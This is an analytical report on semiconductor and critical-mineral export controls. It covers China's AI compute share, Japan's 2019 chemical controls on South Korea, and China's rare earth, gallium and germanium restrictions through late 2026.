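Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. This figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates that try to include everything. Adding up the supply gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while estimating from the work that Chinese AI systems do gives about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk admits that this close agreement may be luck, and both estimates depend on how much compute China rents.

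The table compares these estimates with a world total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies the figure in the first row, and the second row adds the report's median estimate of smuggled chips.

| What the estimate includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made in China | about 1.2 million | 6% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | about 1.9 million | 9% |
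| All of these, plus rented chips | about 2.7 million | 14% |

Smuggling and renting may therefore have more than doubled the compute available to Chinese developers. The total was still small for a whole country, given that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

China's own production will not change this soon. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI compute before the controls, so Chinese chipmakers had a great deal to replace. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of its estimates. Feith's analysis for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate, that Huawei will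 make 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a report that Huawei planned to make only 600,000 910Cs that year, but the plan covered just one model and was made before Huawei could count on large numbers of the 950PR.

### The case that the controls slowed China

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek served its R1 model to users at low speed to save compute. It later tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. These difficulties are good evidence because both companies had commercial reasons to hide them.

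Feith adds that leadership in AI increasingly depends on scale. Developers with more chips can train larger models, test more ideas and serve more people. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expects the gap to reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei can partly make up for this by linking more of its chips together, as it has done in a 384-chip system. Epoch AI thinks this is where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. But linking chips does not reduce the memory Huawei needs for them.

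### The case that they failed

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, April 2026) argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail to slow China. It gives three reasons. Smugglers get around the rules, and smuggling appears to be growing. Developers increasingly improve their models with better algorithms instead of more computing power. And countries will benefit from AI by using it widely, often through small models that need few advanced chips.

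The first reason is well supported, although even with smuggled chips China has a small share of the world's compute. The second is weaker than it seems. Chatham House points out that the controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a competitive model for far less money than its American rivals spent. But DeepSeek used H800s, which the first rule allowed Nvidia to sell to China, so its success is better evidence of a gap in that rule than of the effect of withholding chips. Chatham House also accepts that the controls have limited the compute available to Chinese companies, and two of the measures it recommends, limits on training compute and checks on cloud customers, would themselves work by controlling compute.

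Its third reason is a better objection if the United States wants an economic lead, because a country can gain a lot from AI without having the best model. But using AI widely also takes compute, and running a model for hundreds of millions of daily users can take more chips than training it did.

Others accept that the controls slow China now but object to their long-term effects. ICLE describes a dispute about timing between Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Ben Thompson of Stratechery. Amodei expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 and argued that the United States should keep its advantage in chips until then. Thompson thought that if powerful AI took longer, a ban on chips would mainly help China's own chip industry. He would have allowed chip sales and tightened the controls on chipmaking machines, much as Khan proposed in 2019. He also worried that if Chinese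 companies could not buy from TSMC, China would lose less by starting a war over Taiwan that destroyed TSMC's fabs.

AI's rapid progress since then strengthens Amodei's side of this argument. On the other side, the controls have brought customers to Chinese chip designers, as they have to Chinese toolmakers. But China's refusal to let in more H200s suggests that it would keep protecting its chip designers if the controls ended.

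### Why the gap between models does not settle it

*US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in 2023. The narrowing could mean that the controls failed, but the gap might have closed completely without them. To judge whether they worked, one would have to know how good Chinese models would be if China had been free to buy chips.

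The figure is hard to interpret. The 2023 figure is a range, which suggests that it combines several tests, and the single number for 2026 may not measure the same thing. Gaps on any test also shrink as models approach full marks. A model that scores 94.3 per cent makes nearly twice as many mistakes as one that scores 97 per cent, although their scores differ by only 2.7 points. The comparison also covers only models that companies have released.

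A small gap is also what one would expect if catching up is cheap. Suppose the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of c each year. A developer with 1/R of the leader's compute can then match the leader's current model after

ln R / ln c years

The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls each year as methods improve. With a tenth of the leader's compute, China's best developer would be about two years behind if that requirement fell threefold a year, one year behind if it fell tenfold, and seven months behind if it fell 60-fold, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated. So a gap of only some months does not show that chips make little difference. With the same methods and ten times as many chips, the Chinese developer might have no gap.

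The number of people a country can serve with its models and the number of experiments its researchers can run would measure a chip shortage better than a comparison of the two best models, which shows neither. Slow service, higher chip prices and the failed training of R2 suggest that the controls slowed China, but this evidence is not enough to say by how many months.

### Slowing China and slowing the frontier

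Frontier AI development sped up while China was short of chips. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. The controls were meant to keep the United States ahead, so this speedup does not mean they failed.

They may even have helped American developers slightly, by leaving them more of TSMC's scarce capacity. Suppose that Chinese companies would have owned 15 per cent of the world's compute without the controls, instead of 5 per cent, and that total production would have been the same. Everyone else would have had 85 per cent instead of 95. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the difference is worth

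ln (95 / 85) / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.12 years

or about six weeks of growth for developers outside China. The 15 per cent is only an illustration, and Nvidia might have ordered more from TSMC if it had been free to sell to China. But restricting a single country's purchases cannot slow everyone if other customers are waiting to buy the same chips.

Not all of China's ways around the controls would work against a worldwide halt. Smugglers need a country where the chips are on sale, Chinese developers can rent compute only because other companies keep building data centres, and distillation needs somebody else to train a better model first. A halt to chip sales everywhere would leave smugglers nowhere to buy chips and would gradually weaken renting and distillation. Developers could still stockpile before the halt began, and if it covered only memory, chip designers could switch to slower kinds of memory,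 as Huawei did with the 950PR.

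## Japan's 2019 controls on chip chemicals for South Korea

Chip factories use chemicals every day, and some spoil within months. Withholding one should therefore stop production sooner than withholding machines, and buyers have less chance to stockpile than Huawei had with memory. In July 2019, Japan tightened export licensing for three materials that South Korea's chip and display makers needed. The dispute behind the decision was unrelated to chips, and the change applied only to those materials and only to South Korea. Economists can therefore treat it as a natural experiment, comparing the three materials with products whose licensing Japan did not change.

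### The dispute and the new rule

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War, when Japan ruled Korea. Japan replied that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 its trade ministry, METI, announced the new controls. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) reports that METI said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of products with military uses. METI did not cite the court's ruling, but Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, later wrote in a memoir that the Korean government's failure to resolve the labour dispute had led to the controls. Japan was apparently seeking a concession, not trying to set back South Korea's chip industry.

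Before 4 July, exporters could use bulk licences, which cover many shipments over about three years. From that date, Japan still allowed the exports, but exporters had to apply for a licence for each shipment, and officials could refuse.

| Material | Use | Japan's share of world supply | Japan's share of Korean imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning wafers | 70% of the grade for etching | 43% |
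| Photoresist | Light-sensitive coating for lithography | 90% | 94% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Tough, heat-resistant plastic for flexible screens | 90% | 45% |

The world shares come from Japanese press reports cited in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context*. Goodman, Kim and VerWey (2019) could not confirm the share for polyimide. The import shares come from *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) and cover the 18 months before the controls.

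The import shares are misleading because customs codes combine ordinary and specialised grades. South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from China than from Japan, but the Chinese product was not pure enough for advanced chips. Japan made less than 5 per cent of the world's hydrogen fluoride. Its companies imported crude material from China and removed impurities that would ruin a chip even in tiny amounts. Japan's export controls covered only the photoresist used in EUV lithography, which made up less than 1 per cent of its customs category by weight. On a narrower count by South Korea's trade association, Japan supplied 94 per cent of South Korea's fluorinated polyimide.

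### Hydrogen fluoride

In July Japan sent South Korea 479 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, 84 per cent less than in June, according to official figures in The Japan Times (2019). Shipments recovered to 794 tonnes in December, 838 times the November figure, according to Kwon's *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*. November's shipments must therefore have been less than a tonne.

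Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of the controlled chemicals to South Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries. They estimate that the controls cut the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019. To check whether this result could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times for products and countries that the controls did not affect. The real fall stood out clearly from those results.

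Korean chipmakers bought more from Taiwan and the United States. China's share of Korean imports also rose, but only because total imports fell; Kim finds that the value of hydrogen fluoride imports from China dropped by about 35 per cent. Korean producers supplied much of the remaining shortfall. One of them, Soulbrain, finished expanding its plant early and by January 2020 could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of the highest purity, according to Asia Economy's *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*. SK Materials began mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas in mid-2020, and by that September Samsung was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in some of its manufacturing. Korean industry therefore took between six months and a year to replace a large part of the Japanese supply.

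Kim writes that Japan did not restrict any exports in practice, and explains the change by uncertainty and extra paperwork. In Kim's model, buyers who fear a refusal stockpile Japanese material, while the paperwork makes that material more expensive and encourages them to buy elsewhere. If stockpiling is left out, the model implies

J/O after = J/O before × (1 + t)^(−σ)

Here J is imports from Japan, O is imports from other countries, t is the rise in the cost of buying from Japan, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between Japanese and other supplies. The table applies this formula to Kim's figures.

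| Material | Rise in cost (t) | σ | Japan's share before | Share the formula predicts | Actual share, July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 20% | 5.12 | 43% | 23% | 11% |
| Photoresist (without Belgium) | 8% | 2.16 | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 12% | 3.61 | 45% | 35% | 40% |

The predictions are fairly close for photoresist and polyimide, but Japan's share of hydrogen fluoride fell much further than would be expected from paperwork alone. One likely reason is that Japanese officials held back licences. The producer Morita Chemical could not get a permit for six months, according to an Asahi Shimbun report relayed in Asia Economy's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*. Korean subsidies for local producers may also have contributed. The 20 per cent estimate is weak in any case,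 because Kim based it on how much more hydrogen fluoride South Korea bought from the United States after a 2012 trade agreement, and those purchases were tiny both before and after.

### Photoresist and polyimide

Korean companies stockpiled photoresist when Japan's controls threatened their supply. Imports from Japan nearly doubled in July 2019, fell by two-thirds two months later, and were back at their old level after a year. Stockpiling could not have protected the companies for long, because photoresist keeps for only three to six months.

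Japan approved some photoresist shipments in August and allowed three-year bulk licences again in December (Shilov, 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). Samsung also obtained a six-to-ten-month supply of EUV photoresist from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR makes it in a joint venture with the research institute imec.

Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in value in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that the Belgian shipments now included EUV photoresist. EUV photoresist costs $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while the average price of all Japanese photoresist sold to South Korea in 2018 was about $150 a kilogram.

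South Korea still depended on Japanese suppliers when it bought photoresist from Belgium. The Japanese company JSR part-owned the Belgian plant, and Kim found that Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time as Belgium's exports to South Korea. Some of the photoresist may have been made in Japan and shipped through Belgium.

Photoresist is harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride because its recipe has to suit a particular customer's process. Goodman and colleagues describe how a chipmaker sends its requirements to a supplier, tests samples and asks for changes, which can take weeks or months. The supplier then needs several more months to produce the recipe in quantity without losing quality. A chipmaker that changes supplier has to repeat this process, even if the new product is nominally the same. In 2019 Korean suppliers made photoresist only for older nodes. Dongjin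 Semichem, one of those suppliers, began mass-producing a more advanced kind at the end of 2022, more than three years after the controls began.

The controls on polyimide had less effect. Imports from Japan rose by 9 per cent in July 2019 but averaged 17 per cent below their earlier level over the 18 months from July, while China's share grew slightly. Makioka and Zhang found no clear effect, probably because the controls covered only some grades. Polyimide also matters less for AI, because in this case it was used mainly in screens.

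### Whether chip output fell

South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but Makioka and Zhang do not consider this good evidence of a chemical shortage. World demand for memory chips fell in the second half of the year, and their method could not separate the effect of weaker demand on total chip exports from that of a shortage. A year after the controls began, Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* reported no serious harm to Korean companies. South Korea also imported more Japanese photoresist in 2020 than in 2019, and ETNews attributes the increase to a boom in the Korean chip industry. A small, temporary loss of output is possible, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with these reports.

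The controls may have affected investment more than output. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands were 99 per cent lower in the third quarter of 2019 than they would have been without the controls. They suggest that chipmakers postponed buying machines because they could not count on getting the chemicals. The drop was brief, and a few postponed lithography machines could account for much of it, since each one is expensive. South Korea's exports of chipmaking machines to China rose about eightfold at the same time. Samsung and SK Hynix both have factories in China, where the Japanese rule did not apply, so they may have moved some production there.

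### Why Korean factories kept running

South Korea depended on Japan for each material, but for different reasons. For hydrogen fluoride, the difficult step was purification, and Korean companies were evidently close to mastering it. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) studied listed Korean companies that could make the restricted materials. After 2019, these companies expanded their factories and sold more but did not spend more on research, which suggests that they had lacked capacity and customers more than knowledge. Baek and colleagues also found no evidence that government subsidies led to more research, although subsidised companies became more profitable.

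Korean chipmakers could also afford to pay more. They bought about $67 million worth of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018, a trivial amount for an industry that earned about a fifth of the country's export income. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor, compared getting the three materials by other routes to paying 110 or 120 won for something that used to cost 100.

South Korea had no real substitute for Japanese EUV photoresist. Its factories kept running because Japan granted licences and JSR could supply them from Belgium. A full embargo might have been far more damaging. Japan could also have refused licences for shipments to Belgium, and Korean stocks would then have spoiled or run out within months, long before Dongjin was ready. JSR and its Japanese competitor Tokyo Ohka Kogyo also have plants in other countries, including South Korea, but it is not clear that these could have made enough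 EUV photoresist. Japan may therefore be able to disrupt chip production much faster by cutting off photoresist than a halt to sales of EUV machines would.

### The cost to Japan

Morita, a Japanese chemical company, sold over 90 per cent of its exports to South Korea, and its annual profit fell by 90 per cent after the controls. Makioka and Zhang looked at Morita and three other Japanese chemical companies. The four companies' sales in Japan fell every year from 2019 to 2021, while their Korean subsidiaries doubled their investment in 2019 and then sold more. Investment by four Korean competitors roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020. These are simple comparisons over time, so growing demand for chips may explain part of the Korean increase.

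By restricting three materials, Japan also gave Korean companies a reason to look for alternatives to many others, and they prepared for controls that never came. Kim modelled what they would have done if Japan had restricted other chip materials, and for some of those materials the prediction matched their actual purchases. The Korean government named 100 products to make at home and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years. Japan's share of imports of 100 key products fell from 33 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Negotiations on Lifting Korea-Japan Export Restrictions*.

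### After the controls ended

In March 2023 a new South Korean government announced that a third party would compensate the victims of forced labour. Japan then restored bulk licences for all three materials, and South Korea withdrew its complaint to the World Trade Organization. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) instead attributes the return of bulk licences to improvements in South Korea's export controls.

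Japan obtained a concession after 44 months, but the controls probably contributed little to it. By then Korean chipmakers had replaced most of their Japanese hydrogen fluoride and had been able to buy photoresist under bulk licences for more than three years.

The table shows Japan's share of Korean imports. The 2019 and 2022 figures come from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, and the 2018 and 2024 photoresist figures come from SemiMedia (2025).

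| Material | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | over 40% | 32% | 8% | over 20% (2023) |
| Photoresist | 93% | 88% | 77% | 65% (2024) |
| Fluorinated polyimide | – | 43% | 33% | – |

By the end of 2023, Japanese hydrogen fluoride had regained about half its former share of South Korea's imports. That figure overstates the recovery because it leaves out what Korean companies make at home. Mizuho Bank's research department (2023) expected no full recovery, since chipmakers had little reason to give up a local product that was just as pure. It thought Japanese producers might have lost less if they had exported from plants abroad or built more in South Korea. It said makers of EUV photoresist had supply routes that the controls did not reach.

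Japan's share of photoresist imports kept falling after the controls ended, though this share excludes imports from the Belgian plant of JSR, a Japanese company. The Asahi Shimbun puts Japan's share of polyimide at about 90 per cent even after 2020, much higher than the figure in the table, presumably because it counts a narrower group of products.

South Korea has also become more dependent on China. OEC, a trade data service, reports that China supplied $176 million of the $215 million in hydrogen fluoride that South Korea imported in 2022. Japanese companies still dominate the supply of some materials for newer products. TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025) cites a Korean report that SK Hynix relies on them for key materials and equipment used to make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory.

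## China's controls on rare earths and other minerals

Japan gained little from its controls on chip chemicals, but China gained more from its controls on rare earth exports in 2025. It tightened them twice that year, and each time the United States eased some of its own restrictions within three months. China had also restricted minerals during disputes in 2010 and from 2023, but gained much less.

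### What the minerals are and where chips need them

Rare earths are 17 metals: scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides. Most are fairly common, but they occur mixed in the same ores and are so chemically similar that they are hard to separate. A refinery typically dissolves the ore and passes it through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which separates the elements a little more. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, add that most ores contain radioactive thorium and that processing is toxic, so regulation makes processing more expensive.

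Gallium and germanium are not rare earths. Gallium has no deposits of its own, so producers extract traces of it from aluminium ore while refining the aluminium. Germanium comes mainly from zinc refining and coal ash.

| Mineral | Some uses in the AI supply chain |
|---|---|
| Neodymium, with some dysprosium or terbium | Strong magnets for motors in chipmaking machines and for hard disks |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines |
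| Erbium | Amplifiers for long fibre-optic links |
| Gallium | Efficient power supplies, and lasers that send data between servers |
| Germanium | Parts of some transistors, and the glass in optical fibres |

China's power comes mainly from refining. Akimitsu puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, at 8,100 for rare earth processing and close to 9,800 for gallium production, where 10,000 is a monopoly. For every mineral with reported reserves, he finds that reserves are the least concentrated and refining the most. A country that opens a mine therefore still depends on China if it has to send the ore there for processing.

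### The 2010 cut in shipments to Japan

In July 2010 China cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, saying it wanted to stop illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and reports soon followed that China had stopped all rare earth shipments to Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September.

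Prices rose about tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium, according to Alfaro and colleagues. Prices peaked in 2011. For comparison, the 1974 oil shock raised oil prices by around 300 per cent.

The halt in shipments can hardly have caused a serious shortage by the time Japan released the captain, though the release looks like a concession. China was also pressuring Japan in other ways, such as by detaining four Japanese citizens. The Chinese government denied there was an embargo, and Japanese customs data show no clear pattern of missing shipments. Japan did not give up its claim to the islands. The price rise is also poor evidence of the halt's effect, because the quota had cut supplies to every country two months earlier.

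China kept the quota in place longer but won no clear concession from it. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged the quota at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China in 2014. China abolished the quota the following year.

### Gallium and germanium from 2023

In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its first controls on immersion lithography machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month. Shipments resumed in the autumn, but by the end of 2024 prices outside China had roughly doubled.

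China went further on 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its ban on high-bandwidth memory. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that under the new rule, officials would in principle refuse exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would check graphite exports more strictly. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America story, says many people saw this as retaliation for the American chip controls.

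The United States made no visible concession in return for these metals alone, and it kept tightening its chip controls. China's near-monopoly on gallium gave it little leverage here, probably for two reasons. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, which could still apply for Chinese licences, so a ban on sales to the United States missed most of the fabs. And the quantities are tiny. American companies use roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year. At $600 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost

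20,000 × $600 = $12 million

A buyer can easily afford to stockpile that much or pay an intermediary in a third country. Antimony, for example, reached American buyers through Thailand and Mexico during China's ban.

### The rare earth controls of 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. This time the rule applied to every destination. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and the price of dysprosium in Europe roughly tripled. Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it had no magnets, but no leading chip factory is known to have closed for that reason.

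In May the two countries cut their tariffs on each other. The United States then accused China of holding back export licences and restricted sales of chip design software to Chinese companies. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more exports, and in early July the United States lifted the software restrictions. Later that month it promised licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, a decision the American commerce secretary linked to China resuming mineral exports.

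The software restrictions were only weeks old, so the United States gave up little by lifting them. Its reversal on the H20 was a larger concession, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it.

#### The October rules on advanced chips

On 9 October China announced much broader controls. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), set out these rules for companies outside China:

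- They would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, and sputtering targets to another foreign country, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value. A sputtering target is a piece of metal from which a fab knocks atoms onto a wafer to form a thin film.
- They would also need a licence for listed items made with Chinese rare earths and Chinese technology for refining or magnet-making.
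- Officials would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the machines and materials for either. The same applied to research on AI with potential military uses.
- Officials would in principle refuse exports for military use.

The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements No. 61* calls this the first time China had extended its export controls to goods made abroad. The rules closely followed American controls. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the chip thresholds as almost identical. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that China also copied a recent American rule covering companies at least half owned by a restricted company.

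The 0.1 per cent threshold probably excludes EUV machines and AI chips, but it could catch individual motors. A $400 million EUV machine would need to contain $400,000 worth of controlled rare earths. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most of the machine's magnets, is not counted. If dysprosium costs $800 a kilogram and makes up 5 per cent of a magnet's weight, the machine would need 500 kilograms of dysprosium, or 10 tonnes of magnets. On the same assumptions, a $100,000 motor would reach the threshold with only 2.5 kilograms of magnets. A $30,000 AI chip would need $30 worth of controlled rare earths, far more than it is likely to contain.

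China would therefore have had more power over the parts and materials used in chipmaking than over finished chips. That could be enough to disrupt chipmaking, since a toolmaker cannot finish a machine without its motor.

#### The truce

The rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them before then. After threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff, Trump met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China agreed to pause the October controls for a year and also paused its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. The United States cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 per cent and suspended for a year its rule on companies half owned by restricted ones.

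The rare earth controls probably helped win these concessions, given the timing. China had also stopped buying American soybeans, which hurt farmers whom Trump wanted to help. American governments had usually presented export controls as a matter of national security, not something to trade away. But the ownership rule was less than two weeks old when China announced the October controls, so each government mostly gave up a recent measure. The United States kept its bans on EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's best chips.

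| Episode | Effect on supply | What China obtained | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2010 | Prices up 10- to 45-fold | Release of the captain | He was free within weeks, and China used other pressure |
| Gallium and germanium, from 2023 | Prices about doubled | Nothing visible until the 2025 truce | The truce followed the stronger rare earth controls |
| Rare earths, April 2025 | Magnet exports down by about three-quarters in May | Lower tariffs, design software, the H20 | The United States also wanted to end the tariff war, and Nvidia lobbied |
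| Rare earths, October 2025 | Broadest rules never took effect | A lower tariff and suspension of the ownership rule | Both sides mainly withdrew recent measures |

### The truce in late 2026

China paused only part of its controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that the pause covers five rare earths, including erbium, and some refining technology and battery materials. Exporters still need a licence for each shipment of the seven elements China restricted in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium.

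These licences may also encourage manufacturers to move to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, electronic components or products made by further processing magnets need no export licence, so a foreign company can avoid the delay by having its components made in China. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggested in October 2025 that one of China's aims might be to strengthen its hold on industries that use rare earths.

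Both sides have added restrictions despite the truce. In August 2026 China tightened its export controls on drones and key components in response to American measures, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). On 16 November the United States issued its rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule went against agreements between the two leaders, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

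China extended its pause on rare earth controls on 9 November, but only until 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The summit, which Russia's president also attended, produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Even so, on 24 November China extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January, while keeping a separate ban on exports to American military users. The next day the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods.

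A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of goodwill. China also has its own reasons to avoid a fight. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

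IFP warned that if the United States gave up chip controls in exchange for rare earths, China would have more reason to escalate later. China can still escalate because it has extended its pauses for only two months at a time. But the threat of escalation did not prevent the November rule on rented chips, so China's leverage over American chip policy is limited.

### How buyers responded

Buyers first responded to the 2010 cut by holding on to what they had. The Japanese company Santoku had stored a year's supply of recyclable waste from magnet-making. Its customers asked it to build up two years' supply instead of using any. Such stockpiling protects the buyer but makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

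New mines and refineries came slowly. With Japanese financing, the Australian company Lynas began refining in Malaysia in 2013 at a plant planned years before the crisis. Mountain Pass in California, once the world's main source of rare earths, reopened, but its owner soon went bankrupt. The mine resumed production in 2018 under a new company, with a Chinese mining company as a minority shareholder. Recycling was rarely profitable because most products contain so little of these metals.

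Manufacturers had more success in using less of the rare earths. Toyota, Honda, Tesla, General Motors and other companies announced efforts to reduce or replace them. Daesung Electric, a South Korean company, redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare earth magnet and mentioned the price rise in its patent application. But substitutes often have drawbacks. For example, an electric car motor with ordinary ferrite magnets is about 30 per cent heavier than one with rare earth magnets.

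#### Evidence on innovation

Alfaro and colleagues tested whether the 2010 restrictions led to more innovation of this kind. They first estimated each industry's sensitivity to a shortage:

sensitivity = sum over elements of (amount the industry needs × difficulty of replacing the element)

They then collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used a language model to assign them to industries and identify those for inventions that improved or avoided the use of rare earths. Finally, they compared more and less sensitive industries before and after 2010.

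Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more sensitive than average had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after the restrictions. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3 per cent over eight years. In China, where rare earths remained plentiful, the researchers found no significant increase in either.

The explanation depends on how easily an industry can replace rare earths with other inputs. If their price rises by a factor of p, an industry's spending on rare earths relative to its other inputs changes by a factor of

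p^(1−σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold price rise makes relative spending about 3.2 times as high, so inventions that save rare earths become more valuable. With σ at 2, companies switch to other inputs and relative spending falls by 90 per cent, which leaves little reason to invent anything. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that σ is well below 1 in many industries.

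Demand for electric cars and wind turbines also grew after 2010 and could have produced similar results. The researchers accounted for changes in demand and for subsidies, and they point out that the surge in patents faded after China lifted its quota in 2015, although demand for green technology did not fade. The export result is less consistent than the patent result, because the estimate for American exports alone is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both results compare industries with each other, so they do not show that rare earth users as a whole gained from the shortage.

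In one economic model, China's restrictions badly hurt other countries if technology stays the same, but the damage almost disappears if companies can innovate. A supplier's leverage may therefore be strongest in the first months or years, before its customers have redesigned their products.

### Why China kept its position

China produced 27 per cent of the world's rare earths in 1990. The government had supported exporters since 1985, and Chinese producers benefited from good deposits, cheap labour and weak environmental rules. By 2009 China accounted for 98 per cent of world rare earth mining.

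Since then China's share of mining has fallen to about 60 per cent, but the country still does about 90 per cent of the processing. Other countries have thus opened mines but not nearly enough refineries to process the ore.

The main obstacle was price. A new refinery takes years to build and needs high prices for years afterwards. But prices began falling in late 2011, partly because China relaxed its restrictions and partly because manufacturers had learned to use less. The innovation that protected buyers from China therefore also made it harder for China's competitors to survive. South Korean producers of hydrogen fluoride had an easier task in 2019 because they had less left to learn and had large customers nearby.

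Governments responded differently after the 2025 controls. Thakare and Verma's *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* describes those controls as one of the decade's most consequential industrial shocks. In July 2025 the US Defense Department invested $400 million in MP Materials, the current owner of Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, which protects the company if China lets prices fall again. Lynas has also begun to separate dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia. But China's share of refining is unlikely to fall much until large new plants are in production.

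### Retaliation and the chip supply chain

A government that restricts chips may have to protect unrelated industries from retaliation. American controls on chipmaking machines take years to have their full effect on China, while a shortage of Chinese magnets closed an American car factory within about two months. China can therefore harm the United States before the American controls have achieved much. Before restricting exports, a supplier that wants to withstand retaliation needs stocks or other sources of the minerals its rival controls.

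China could also use minerals to slow AI development in other countries. If it refused to license exports of magnets, yttrium or sputtering targets for advanced chipmaking, this would affect fabs in Taiwan and South Korea and their toolmakers. Fabs would probably run short of sputtering targets first, because chipmaking uses them up, whereas the magnets in installed machines last for years. But Chinese chipmakers would keep their supply, so the refusal would slow China's rivals rather than everyone.

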